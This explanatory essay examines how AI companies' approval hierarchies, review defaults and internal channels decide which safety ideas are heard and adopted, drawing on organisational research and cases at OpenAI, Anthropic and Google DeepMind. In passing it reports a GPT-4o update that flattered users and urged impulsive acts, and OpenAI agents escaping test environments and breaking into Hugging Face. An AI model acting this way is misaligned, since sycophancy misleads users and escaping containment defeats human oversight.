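# How AI Developers' Internal Decision Structures Affect Which Safety Ideas Are Heard and Adopted

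## From a researcher's idea to a company decision

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, divide safety work much as older industries do. Researchers and engineers work with the models every day, so they are usually the people who notice that a model behaves dangerously or think of a way to make it safer. Executives and the board of directors above them have the power to delay a launch, move money and computing power between teams, and rewrite the company's rules. A developer's internal decision structure connects the two groups. It determines who may propose something, who has to listen, whose approval the proposal needs, and what happens when nobody answers it.

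A safety idea is a warning, a proposed safeguard, a research method or a rule change meant to reduce harm from AI systems. It surfaces when it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. Adoption comes much later, when the company has accepted the idea, paid for it, built it and kept it in use. An executive's agreement in a meeting does not count as adoption, and many ideas surface but are never adopted.

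### Four kinds of safety idea

One episode at OpenAI contains an example of each kind. In late April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) how it had passed the company's checks.

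Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand before launch warned that the new version "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's researchers were already studying mirroring and emotional reliance, but the company had not yet made this work part of its pre-launch checks. After withdrawing the version, OpenAI announced an optional "alpha" phase for some launches, in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before everyone else gets it. It also changed its rules so that problems such as deception, hallucination (a model making things up) or an unsuitable personality could block a launch even when the usage figures looked good.

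These ideas require quite different things from a company. A warning is of little use after the launch, so it has to reach one person with the power to stop the launch in time. A safeguard needs engineers to build it and further resources at every launch. A research method needs funding for months of work that may produce nothing. A rule change is easy to write down, but it restricts the people who must approve it. A company that is good at hearing one kind of idea therefore won't necessarily be good at hearing the others.

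### Who handles an idea

- A researcher or engineer finds the problem or has the idea, and usually controls little beyond their own project.
- The product team owns the launch date and would have to live with the safeguard.
- The head of safety chooses which findings to take to the top, and competes with other executives for staff and computing power.
- A review committee reads the evidence on a model's risks and recommends what to do; OpenAI's is the Safety Advisory Group, while Anthropic has an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out its safety policy.
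- The chief executive can normally overrule everyone below, and answers for revenue as well as for safety.
- The board appoints the chief executive and oversees the largest decisions, at OpenAI through a Safety and Security Committee.
- An outside assessor tests models or inspects procedures, sees what the developer agrees to show, and can advise or publish but not decide.

### The stages, and where ideas get lost

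| Stage | What happens | How the idea gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed | Someone sees a problem or thinks of a remedy | The tests do not measure it and nobody is looking |
| Voiced | That person tells someone who could act on it | They expect to suffer for it, or to achieve nothing, and stay silent |
| Passed on | A manager carries it towards someone with authority | The manager softens it or leaves it out of the summary |
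| Reviewed | People with the relevant knowledge weigh it | They have too little time, or trust figures that miss the problem |
| Decided | Someone with authority says yes or no | The answer is no, or never comes |
| Resourced | The company assigns people, money and computing power | The yes arrives without a budget |
| Built | Engineers turn it into working code or a procedure | The next launch takes the engineers away |
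| Kept | The company goes on using it | A reorganisation or a quiet edit to the rules removes it |

Real cases are less orderly than the table. A single engineer on night duty may notice a problem, review it and decide what to do within ten minutes. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance before the issue played any part in a launch decision.

Outsiders have only fragmentary information about these stages. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over his fears about the technology and said so publicly. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) quoted one Anthropic employee's reaction in a staff group chat: "It's what we've all been saying." Another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. A complaint in such a chat has not surfaced if nobody there can make decisions, even if many colleagues agree with it. Six of the employees interviewed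 for the article said colleagues had gone further and urged top executives to pause.

Companies sometimes fail to act on safety problems that their staff have already noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models. People at OpenAI had seen signs weeks earlier that agents were getting out of their test environments, but the company failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on OpenAI's own technical report.

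Safety ideas can also be lost after a company accepts them, though these losses get less attention. A 2024 Obsolete Newsletter article on the resignation of Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for very advanced AI, recounted reports that the company never provided computing power it had promised for safety research. If those reports are accurate, OpenAI accepted the idea but didn't supply the resources it needed. OpenAI has also dissolved teams set up to pursue particular lines of safety work, including Superalignment and Mission Alignment, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. The company distributed Superalignment's work among other teams, and it is hard to judge from outside how much of that work continued.

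### Frontier safety frameworks

Since 2024, developers have based these reviews and decisions at least partly on written frontier safety frameworks. A framework is a developer's published rules for assessing dangerous capabilities and deciding on safeguards. It typically lists a few catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a threshold for each, with precautions tied to the threshold. Twelve companies published one after an international summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them all against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Two of the weaknesses they found matter most to an employee with an idea. First, most of the companies score near zero on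 commitments to look for risks they have not already listed, so an employee worried about a new risk has no obvious way to get it considered. (Flattery was one such risk, and OpenAI conceded that it reviewed general model behaviour less formally than the risks it already tracked.) Second, most use phrases like "may consider" for large steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Some revisions have weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. California's SB-53 gives the frameworks some legal weight by requiring large developers to publish them and allowing fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. But Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, and they warn that companies may not do what they commit to on paper.

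### False rejection and false acceptance

A false rejection occurs when a company turns down an idea that would have helped. A false acceptance occurs when it adopts one that does not help or does harm, such as a filter that refuses harmless medical questions or a month of tests that could never have detected the danger they were for. Both terms refer to the decision about the idea, not the model. OpenAI's launch of the GPT-4o update is therefore a false rejection, because the company rejected its testers' warning by releasing the product.

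OpenAI had reason to launch the update. Its automated evaluations were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some testers had misgivings, but they had not named flattery as the problem, and several were more bothered by a change in tone and style. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and user results, and later called this "the wrong call". None of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, so the good results did not show whether the update was sycophantic.

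Companies notice their false acceptances more readily than their false rejections, mostly because adopted ideas leave more evidence. Somebody maintains an adopted idea, it uses computing power, users complain about it, and a product manager can switch it off for a small group and see what improves. A rejected idea leaves at most a paragraph in an old document. A company can recognise a false rejection only after the harm has happened, someone has traced its cause, and someone has remembered that a colleague once proposed the remedy.

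Suppose a developer wrongly turns down twenty ideas, each of which would have prevented an accident with a 2 per cent chance of happening that year. If the accidents are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67 per cent, so the company would probably have a clean record that year despite making twenty mistakes. By contrast, adopting twenty useless safeguards would have taken up engineers' time every week.

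Even after a company adopts a safety idea, it can easily see the drawbacks, but the benefit is often as hard to observe as that of an idea it rejected. A safeguard against a rare accident will usually have a clean record even if it is useless, and the team that runs it can mistake the absence of accidents for proof that it works.

The false rejection in the GPT-4o case came to light because the harm became visible to a very large number of users within about two days, and OpenAI could undo it by restoring the previous version. Much of what safety researchers worry about is rarer, slower or harder to reverse. This is close to the centre of a dispute over iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge. David Robinson, who helped draft the company's framework and oversaw its safety reports for 12 launches, wrote after resigning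 that "the time for trial and error is over", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Trial and error corrects false rejections if the first error is visible and the company can recover from it. The two sides in effect disagree about how many of the remaining errors will meet those conditions.

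Hindsight can also make a warning look more significant than it was, since after almost any failure an investigator can find someone who had a bad feeling beforehand. OpenAI did not report how often testers had found earlier updates slightly off with no trouble afterwards. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether the company had a bad habit of overruling testers or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

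### Why the evidence is thin

Researchers have measured how people speak up, and how their superiors respond, in hospitals and other workplaces. Few studies examine AI developers directly, and applying results from other industries to them is an inference, sometimes a tenuous one. Most of the other evidence is what the companies and their employees choose to disclose.

Internal decisions are confidential by default. Fortune (2026) reported that after the Hugging Face breach, AI executives had to call on OpenAI for details, and OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was still going on. OpenAI published a technical report a month later, but that incident had a victim outside the company. When a manager turns down a safeguard during routine work, there is no public event for outsiders to ask about.

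Employees could fill the gap, but several things hold them back. Some of the AI professionals who described a shift from research towards products in NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits* asked for anonymity because they were not authorised to speak. The Obsolete Newsletter described exit agreements at OpenAI that barred departing staff from disparaging the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was fit to publish. OpenAI did not respond to that article, so his is the only account.

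Companies choose what to disclose about their own decisions. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admits a mistake, which makes the account more credible than a reassurance would be, but it doesn't say how many testers had doubts, whom they told or who made the decision. Successes are just as hard to interpret. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model (the first and largest part of its training) to strengthen security. The company appears to have acted on a safety idea, but outsiders can't tell whether that idea began with a junior engineer's memo or with the chief executive, a distinction central to studying decision structures.

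The people who speak publicly under their own names are often those who lost the argument. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, resigned in 2024 after what he described as a long disagreement with the leadership over the company's priorities. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson thought that he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but the pace inside the company made this next to impossible. Both were unusually well placed to know, and losing an argument does not make anyone wrong. But researchers whose proposals went through without trouble have little reason to write about them, so the public record over-represents refusals that someone resented. It also contains almost nothing about ideas that researchers never voiced. Tom's Guide cautions against assuming that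 everyone who left OpenAI's safety work shared the same disagreement.

In late 2026 Axios cited more than two dozen unnamed people on the dangers of unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted all new training to stop. Employees also feared that executives would put profit first. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...* points out that Axios gave no specific response from the executives to this allegation. Unnamed sources widen the sample and show that staff disagree, but they don't show what share of staff holds each view, or whether executives had already heard and answered the same proposals in private.

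## How levels of approval filter ideas

A company can lose most of its good safety ideas even if every manager is honest, attentive and usually right, if enough managers have to approve each idea. Sah and Stiglitz (1986) explained why in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They started from the fact that people who judge projects sometimes reject good ones and accept bad ones, and asked how the arrangement of those people affects the whole organisation's mistakes. They had central planning and free markets in mind, but Csaszar (2012) points out in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* that many organisations screen proposals in a similar way, including banks choosing loans and film studios judging scripts.

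Sah and Stiglitz compared two extreme structures. Under serial approval, which they called a "hierarchy", every reviewer must approve a project before the organisation adopts it. Under parallel approval, which they called a "polyarchy", approval from any one reviewer is enough. A researcher faces serial approval if her proposal must pass a team lead, then the head of safety, then the chief executive. She has parallel approval if she can instead take it to any of three research leads who each have a budget.

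### A hundred ideas and two reviewers

Suppose each reviewer independently approves a good idea with probability p and a bad idea with probability q. With n reviewers in series, all of them must approve an idea, so a good idea gets through with probability pⁿ and a bad one with probability qⁿ. With n reviewers in parallel, an idea fails only if all of them reject it, so a good idea gets through with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ and a bad one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

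Now take 100 safety ideas, of which 20 would help and 80 would not, and let p be 0.8 and q be 0.3. (Nobody has measured these values at an AI developer. They describe reviewers who are fairly good at the job.)

| Structure | Good ideas adopted, of 20 | Bad ideas adopted, of 80 | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 16 | 24 | 100 |
| Two in series | 12.8 | 7.2 | 140 |
| Two in parallel | 19.2 | 40.8 | 160 |
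| Majority of three | 17.9 | 17.3 | 240 |

The last column assumes that a reviewer looks at an idea only if the earlier verdicts have not already settled it.

Two reviewers in series make an average of 7.2 false rejections, against 0.8 for two in parallel. But the parallel pair also makes 40.8 false acceptances, which is more than half of all the bad ideas. The two structures give different results only when the reviewers disagree, in which case serial approval rejects the idea and parallel approval adopts it. The reviewers disagree on an average of 40 of the 100 ideas, so switching from series to parallel adds 6.4 good ideas and 33.6 bad ones. The switch is worthwhile only if a good idea helps the company more than 5.25 times (33.6 ÷ 6.4) as much as a bad idea harms it.

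That threshold depends heavily on what share of the proposals are good. If half of the 100 ideas were good, it would fall to about 1.3. A company whose researchers submit carefully prepared proposals therefore has more reason to adopt an idea on a single approval than a company that receives many unscreened suggestions, even if its reviewers are no better.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the analysis to committees that require some number of votes between one and all. A majority vote among three reviewers passes a good idea with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³, which is 0.896 here, and a bad one with probability 0.216. It does better than a single reviewer on both counts. It also does better than two reviewers in series once the benefit of a good idea is about twice the harm from a bad one. Two reviewers in parallel do better still only when that ratio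 exceeds 18. Between those ratios, the majority vote is better than either two-reviewer arrangement, if the company can spare the reviewers' time.

A majority of five would do better still, approving 18.8 good ideas and 13.0 bad ones, and larger panels would improve on that, but adding reviewers takes more time. An engineering theorem shows that enough unreliable components, suitably connected, make a completely reliable system. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, did not find this useful as advice for organisations because it relies on an infinite number of components, which to an economist means an infinite cost.

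The share of good ideas adopted falls quickly as levels of approval are added in series. Five successive reviewers, each with the same 80 per cent chance of recognising a good idea, adopt on average 6.6 of the 20 good ideas. They also reject nearly every bad idea, so a company that judged the procedure by the quality of the adopted ideas would rate it highly. Csaszar mentions that new product proposals at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before they reached the chief executive. A good proposal with a 98 per cent chance of passing each of 40 independent reviews would still fail more often than not.

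### What happens if nobody agrees

So far, approval has meant agreeing to do something new. A warning is a request that the company not do something it will otherwise do, so the same reviewers produce the opposite result.

Suppose two people review a launch, and each independently objects with probability 0.8 if the model is dangerous and 0.3 if it is safe. If any one objection stops the launch, they stop 96 per cent of dangerous launches and 51 per cent of safe ones. If both must object, those figures fall to 64 and 9 per cent. The gap between the two rules is wider with five reviewers. Requiring only one objection would stop nearly every dangerous launch but also 83 per cent of safe ones, while requiring all five to object would let about two thirds of dangerous launches go ahead.

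If all five reviewers must approve a launch, any one of them can stop it, so a warning needs to persuade only one reviewer. The number of approval levels at a developer therefore tells an outsider little about how it treats warnings unless the outsider also knows what happens when reviewers disagree. If the launch goes ahead by default, a worried engineer has to persuade everyone, whereas if it waits, the product team has to do the persuading. The default matters most when the evidence is poor, because neither side can prove its case and the default determines the outcome.

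Such a default in effect worked against the testers who had misgivings about the GPT-4o update. A rule that any tester could block a launch would have stopped that update, but it might also have blocked many harmless ones. With a false alarm rate of 0.3 per tester, two testers would be enough to block about half of them. Csaszar describes a "nonconcur" policy at IBM in its mainframe years that let any department veto a project begun anywhere in the firm. Few people would recommend that policy for a company that has to ship products, and competition makes each wrongly delayed launch more expensive.

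A company can ease the choice by separating a short pause from a lasting stop. Suppose any one of three reviewers can pause a launch for two days, but only a majority can extend the stop. With the same probabilities, the reviewers would pause 99 per cent of dangerous launches and 66 per cent of safe ones. After two days, 90 per cent of dangerous launches and 22 per cent of safe ones would stay stopped, and the dangerous share would be higher if the reviewers learned something useful during the pause. The pause causes little disruption if it really lasts only two days. The written procedures of a developer's review committee, and who can overrule it, determine which of these rules it follows.

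Proposed safeguards usually need active approval, because the product already runs without them and will continue to do so if nobody acts. The product team must accept the safeguard, an engineering manager must release people to build it, and someone with a budget must pay for it. This amounts to serial approval, even where no organisation chart shows it. A reviewer who never answers has the same effect as one who says no. If each of two reviewers in series never gets to a quarter of the ideas, p drops from 0.8 to 0.6, and the number of good ideas adopted falls from 12.8 to 7.2, even though neither explicitly rejects any more proposals.

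### When reviewers make the same mistakes

These figures assume that the reviewers' errors are independent, which is the model's weakest assumption when applied to colleagues in the same building. They read the same test results. The second reviewer often knows what the first one decided, and both may know what the chief executive wants to hear. At a fast-growing company, they may also own shares whose value depends on the next launch.

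Suppose the second reviewer goes along with the first half of the time and otherwise judges independently. Two reviewers in series then adopt 14.4 good ideas and 15.6 bad ones, while two in parallel adopt 17.6 good and 32.4 bad. Both results are halfway between those for fully independent reviewers and the single reviewer's 16 good and 24 bad. The threshold remains 5.25, but the choice of structure makes less difference. If the second reviewer always follows the first, both structures adopt the same ideas as a single reviewer, and the second review adds only delay.

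A group of reviewers is much less likely to raise a warning if they all share the same judgement. Suppose each of five reviewers would miss a dangerous model one time in five, and any of them can stop a launch. If their judgements are independent, the group misses the model about three times in 10,000, but if they share one judgement, it still misses one time in five. A company could believe its reviewers were independent when they weren't, because the signatures on the launch document would look the same. Another five people reading OpenAI's evaluations of the GPT-4o update would have been no more likely to notice the model's flattery.

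Shared incentives can also bias reviewers toward approval. Reviewers who all gain from a launch will probably miss more dangers, as well as the same ones, so each reviewer's chance of catching a danger falls below 0.8. Adding reviewers with the same interests can't fix this, but adding one who looks at different evidence, or whose pay does not depend on the launch, might.

Csaszar acknowledges that the model leaves out herding and groupthink, and he did not test independence separately. But he found that the model's main predictions hold in at least one real industry.

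### Mutual funds

The prediction is hard to test in most companies because rejected ideas leave little trace. Mutual funds, which pool investors' money to buy shares, are an exception. Researchers can see which shares a fund bought, which it could have bought, and how all of them performed afterwards.

Csaszar studied 153,457 decisions to buy shares, made by 609 American stock funds between late 2004 and early 2007. He used descriptions from the research firm Morningstar to sort the funds into three groups. In the first group, 324 funds each had one manager. In another 233, several managers decided together, which he treated as unanimous approval, and in the remaining 52, several managers each picked shares on their own. He counted a false acceptance when a fund bought a share that then did worse than the average share of the kind the fund usually bought, and a false rejection when it passed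 over one that did as well or better. To make funds of different sizes comparable, he compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 portfolios drawn at random from the same shares.

The results were as Sah and Stiglitz would have expected. Funds whose managers acted separately bought about 26 different shares a quarter, compared with 16 for funds that required agreement. The first group also made fewer false rejections and more false acceptances, with each difference around 0.15 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is the standard deviation among the random portfolios. Structure explained only a small part of the variation between funds, but Csaszar estimates that reducing one kind of error by 0.15 would raise a 10 per cent annual return to 11.3 per cent. Funds with a single manager fell in between, though not by a statistically significant margin.

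When Csaszar added the two kinds of error together, the three structures had equal totals. Separate managers gained as much by missing fewer good shares as they lost by buying more bad ones. The choice of structure therefore hardly matters to a fund, since missing a dollar of profit costs the same as losing a dollar. In AI safety, the two errors are seldom equally harmful. Csaszar advises using parallel approval where missing good projects is the worse mistake and serial approval where adopting bad ones is worse. Testing an odd monitoring method for a week risks little of a researcher's time, so one approval should usually be enough. An extra filter on every answer a popular model gives to medical questions should usually need more than one, because a bad filter could affect many users.

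The study has several limits. Csaszar observed each fund's structure only once, in December 2007, after the decisions he was measuring, although such structures rarely changed. The structures were not randomly assigned. Where Morningstar named several managers without explaining how they decided, he assumed that they needed to agree. His sample included no funds that used majority voting. He also found no effect of structure on decisions to sell, which the fund managers he spoke to described as largely automatic, so approval levels seem to matter where people deliberate.

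Institutional Investor's *Mutual Fund Teams That Are More Democratic Outperform Their Autocratic Peers* reports research by Saurin Patel, Sergei Sarkissian and Yu Xia in which fund teams with more equal members earned higher annual returns and picked shares more skilfully. This research and Csaszar's compare different things, which may explain why the finding seems to conflict with his result on levels. A team of equals may still require everyone's agreement, while a team with a dominant leader may need only the leader's.

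The discussion paper *Organizational Diseconomies in the Mutual Fund Industry* found that centralised funds favoured companies that could be judged on "hard" information, roughly the kind that fits in a spreadsheet, while decentralised funds favoured companies that an investor has to judge from softer impressions. Each type outperformed the other when investing in the kind of company it favoured. A tester's sense that a model feels wrong is soft information. It probably becomes less convincing each time someone summarises it for the next level up, while a favourable user statistic reaches the top unchanged. If the first of two reviewers passes such a warning with probability 0.8 and the second, who has read only a summary, with probability 0.4, about one in three good warnings will get past both.

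### Having ideas and choosing between them

In the model, the hundred ideas already exist before review begins. In a real company, reviewers also affect which ideas people have and are willing to write down. Keum and See (2017), in *The Influence of Hierarchy on Idea Generation and Selection*, used an experiment and a field study to separate hierarchy's effects on generating ideas and on selecting them. They found that hierarchy hurts generation and can help selection.

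Researchers recruited 101 adults online, with an average of 23 years' work experience, and told them to imagine being a junior manager. Some saw an organisation chart with a vice president at the top who would assess their work. The others saw a chart of equals who would evaluate it as a team. Everyone then listed ways to protect the environment and picked the best five ideas from a mixture of their own and 20 that supposedly came from colleagues.

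People under a vice president produced 6.7 ideas on average, and people among equals produced 7.8, of similar quality. Independent raters judged the ideas selected by the hierarchical group to be more original, by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, but no more feasible. The reason for the gain seems to be that the presence of a boss reduced people's bias towards their own ideas by about 40 per cent. Colleagues' ideas made up 63 per cent of the selections in the hierarchical group and 51 per cent in the other. Keum and See used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance. Their experiment also relied on a chart on a screen and a payment of $1.50, which only faintly resemble working for someone who controls your promotion.

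In the field study, where more was at stake, Keum and See obtained three years of sales data for 16 brands owned by one multinational fashion retailer. They asked 13 of the retailer's designers how hierarchical each brand was, using statements such as "I have to ask my boss before I do almost anything", and measured success as the share of the items produced that the brand sold. For basic clothes, where the main task is to select designs from earlier seasons, one extra point of hierarchy on a five-point scale was associated with selling about 3 percentage points more of the stock. For trendy clothes designed months ahead, where designers have to invent something, it was associated with selling about 1 percentage point less. For trendy clothes designed during the season, when designers could choose among fashions already in the shops, it was associated with selling nearly 10 percentage points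 more.

Keum and See counted a clothing design as a miss if it sold less than half of the quantity produced and as a hit if it sold more than 85 per cent. Among clothes designed well in advance, more hierarchical brands had fewer misses in both basic and trendy designs, but they also had fewer hits in the trendy ones. Hierarchy was not randomly assigned, so something else about the stricter brands might explain their sales. Applying these results to AI is also a long inference, but for safety research the loss of hits could be the more serious effect, since one unusually good way of detecting deception in a model may be worth more than a hundred competent minor improvements.

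Keum and See note that their "hierarchy" differs somewhat from Sah and Stiglitz's. They measured how much people have to defer to a boss, while Sah and Stiglitz counted reviewers in a row, each with an equal veto whatever their rank. In most companies a boss can also approve an idea over a subordinate's objection, so a chief executive who hears of an idea directly may adopt it even if three levels of management dislike it. The chain of vetoes applies to ideas that have to travel through those levels to be heard.

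### Who reviews whose idea

Reviewers may also judge ideas differently depending on who proposes them. *Biases in the selection stage of bottom‐up strategy formulation* (Reitzig and Sorenson, 2013) examined innovation proposals at a large multinational consumer goods company and found that evaluators undervalued ideas from outside their own part of the organisation. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Innovation and the enemy within*, the data came from an electronic suggestion box that collected about 10,000 ideas between 2006 and 2008. Middle managers screened the ideas and rated about 42 per cent favourably.

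A modest bias of this kind has a much larger effect when several reviewers must approve an idea in series. Suppose that being an outsider lowers each reviewer's chance of approving a good idea from 0.8 to 0.7. With two reviewers in series, the number of good ideas adopted out of 20 falls from 12.8 to 9.8. With two in parallel, it falls only from 19.2 to 18.2, because an outsider needs just one of them to like the idea. With four in series, the bias eliminates over 40 per cent of the good ideas that would otherwise have been adopted. Safety researchers whose proposals go to product managers are outsiders in this sense, though nobody has published a comparable study of an AI developer.

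Reitzig and Sorenson recommended that managers review only their own department's ideas, rather than having outsiders judge them, so that the same favouritism applies to every idea and the reviewers understand what they are reading. At an AI company, this would work for research methods, which safety researchers can judge and often carry out themselves. It would work less well for a safeguard that a product team has to build, because the safety team's approval would not by itself provide the engineers to build it.

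Companies commonly collect research proposals over a period and then submit them to a panel of senior people, the arrangement examined in *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions*. According to ESMT Berlin's *Innovation challenge*, such panels are less willing to accept new kinds of idea when they have too much to read, and more willing when the applicant works at the same site as the panel member. The article suggests limiting how many projects a panel reviews at once and meeting when a batch is full instead of on a fixed date. This would suit research proposals but not a warning about a launch that is days away, which can't wait for the batch to fill.

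### The case for hierarchy

One good reason for AI developers to keep some levels of approval is that approving an idea does not create anyone to work on it. In the worked example, two reviewers in parallel approve 60 ideas, of which 19.2 are good. If the company has engineers for only 20 projects and picks among the 60 more or less arbitrarily, it will build 6.4 good ones. Two reviewers in series approve exactly 20, of which 12.8 are good. With a fixed number of engineers, the stricter structure therefore produces twice as many useful safeguards, while most of the good ideas approved under the looser one are never built. Somebody has to set priorities, and a person in charge of several teams can compare proposals that no single team sees together.

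The model gives each idea its own value, so it leaves out the ways safeguards can interfere with one another. One team might want to train an AI model not to write out harmful reasoning, while another might rely on reading that reasoning to catch misbehavior. If each team needs only one manager's approval and they ask different managers, the company may adopt both safeguards, and the first could ruin the second. Hierarchy tends to be useful for this kind of coordination. Keum and See cite a study of professional sport in which hierarchy helped basketball teams, whose players depend on one another constantly, and hurt baseball teams, whose players mostly don't. They also cite a review of 83 studies of groups, in which hierarchy had a slightly negative effect on performance on average, though the effect depended strongly on the task.

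Parallel approval also allows a determined person to take a poor idea from one manager to the next until somebody agrees. If the idea then does harm, the manager who agreed can say it was only a trial, and those who declined may never have known about one another. A hierarchy can make one named person answer for the result, but a long chain of approval may not, because each reviewer can rely on the others and no one in particular is responsible for the shared decision. Accountability comes from having an identifiable person who decides, which doesn't require many levels of management.

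A company can also use the two structures one after the other. Suppose it lets either of two research leads approve a small trial, and then keeps only the ideas that the trials support. If trials confirm nine good ideas in ten and wrongly confirm one bad idea in ten, the company ends up with 17.3 good ideas and 4.1 bad ones. That is more good ideas and fewer bad ones than if it required both reviewers to approve each idea, but it has to run 60 trials. According to Keum and See, the design firm IDEO brainstorms in a similar way: people put forward ideas on unsigned notes, and a senior consultant then moderates the discussion and the vote. Trials can show whether a filter annoys users or whether a monitoring tool flags planted misbehaviour. They reveal much less about a precaution against an accident that may happen once in ten years, so for those ideas the company still has to rely on its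 reviewers' judgement.

It is still unknown how many levels a hierarchy needs to produce its benefits. Keum and See could not tell whether their results came from simply having a boss or from how many levels were above the employee. They point out that if one layer is enough to improve selection, but it takes several to discourage new ideas, companies would have a good argument for removing the others.

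## Open channels for proposals

Most companies give employees some way around the levels of management between them and the people who decide. Anyone may write a memo to an executive, post in an internal forum, enter an idea in a suggestion scheme or circulate a research paper. On paper this is parallel approval, because a proposal needs only one interested reader with authority. But the theory assumes that every reviewer gives a verdict, and in most open channels nobody has to give one. (Channels for reporting violations work differently, since they deal with a rule that someone may already have broken.)

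| Channel | What goes in | Who has to read it | What comes out | Where it stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memo to an executive | An argument, sometimes with a draft rule | Nobody, though the addressee may | A decision, a meeting or a referral | The addressee doesn't answer, or forwards it to people who don't |
| Forum or chat | A short message | Nobody | Visible agreement, sometimes a petition | The people who agree have no authority |
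| Suggestion scheme | An idea of a paragraph or so | Screeners, if the company has appointed any | A rating, and money for a few ideas | The screeners have more ideas than time |
| Internal research paper | A method and some results | Reviewers, at companies that require a review | Colleagues who test or copy the method | No product team takes it up |

The entries describe companies in general, not any particular AI developer. A memo can carry a long and complicated proposal, but its progress then depends on one busy person. A suggestion scheme at least makes it somebody's job to read proposals, as it was for the middle managers who screened the ideas in Reitzig and Sorenson's study. Papers suit research methods best, because a colleague who likes a method can often try it without asking permission, which isn't possible with a rule change.

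### Crowded suggestion boxes

Piezunka and Dahlander's *Distant search, narrow attention* (2015) found a serious drawback to inviting more ideas in the hope of getting more good ones. The paper examined how 922 organisations responded to 105,127 suggestions from people outside them. The organisations ranged from city governments to companies in 14 industries, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, in which Piezunka describes the work.

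The study measured three kinds of distance between a suggestion and the organisation that received it: roughly, how unfamiliar the content was, how far the contributor stood from the network of other contributors, and how little the organisation knew the contributor personally. Each kind separately made the organisation less likely to pay attention to the suggestion, and all three effects grew stronger as suggestions accumulated. An organisation that asks outsiders for new ideas and receives many therefore ends up attending mostly to familiar ones. Greve (2015) concludes in *Online Suggestion Boxes* that an unfamiliar idea among many suggestions has to be "truly exceptional" to be used.

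Piezunka compares the problem to an inbox after a week's holiday, when most people deal with the easy requests first. Some organisations make it worse by requiring staff to act on a fixed percentage of suggestions, which rewards them for choosing the quickest ones.

These suggestions came from outsiders, and a safety researcher inside the company is better placed than a stranger using a web form. The evidence on employees is thinner, but it points to similar pressures. Reitzig and Sorenson's evaluators were judging colleagues' ideas and still marked down those from other parts of the company. Haas, Criscuolo and George, in *Which Problems to Solve?*, studied an organisation's online community where employees posted problems and colleagues chose which to answer. They argued that people tend to pick problems close to their own expertise, and that the choice also depends on a problem's length,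 breadth and novelty, and on how many other problems compete with it. Although that community handled questions rather than suggestions, an AI company's internal channels probably work in much the same way, since readers choose what to answer.

In Piezunka and Dahlander's terms, a proposal for a better test of a danger the company already tracks is familiar, while a warning about a danger nobody has listed is distant. A crowded channel is probably a bad place to raise a distant warning.

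Contributors also learn which ideas get chosen. According to the science news service idw, Dahlander, Piezunka and Sanghyun Park later analysed 1.44 million ideas for improving organisations' websites. If an organisation consistently picked similar ideas, contributors adapted their proposals to what it seemed to prefer, and those who thought they had little chance gradually stopped submitting. The organisation would see a rising share of relevant suggestions and might conclude that its scheme was improving.

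Organisations can also receive too few suggestions. Dahlander and Piezunka's *Open to suggestions* found that attempts to attract them are likely to "wither and die", and argued that organisations do better if they post their own ideas to start a debate. Piezunka advises aiming for perhaps 100 ideas from very different people instead of 10,000 from anyone, and suggests emailing a chosen group. A safety team could ask a dozen named people in security, policy and product what worries them, and read all the answers.

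### Alex Turner's proposal at Google DeepMind

The best-documented case of a single proposal moving through a developer's open channels is that of Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026. He wanted Google's contracts to limit military use of its AI. The proposal concerns ethics and use policy more than making models behave safely, but it still counts as a safety idea. The account is Turner's own. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he says that he quotes no private conversations without permission, and that readers can't verify his descriptions of them and should weigh them accordingly.

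Turner began with memos. In February he wrote to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, about the company's sales to American immigration enforcement. Dean suggested emailing the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Turner did, and none of them replied.

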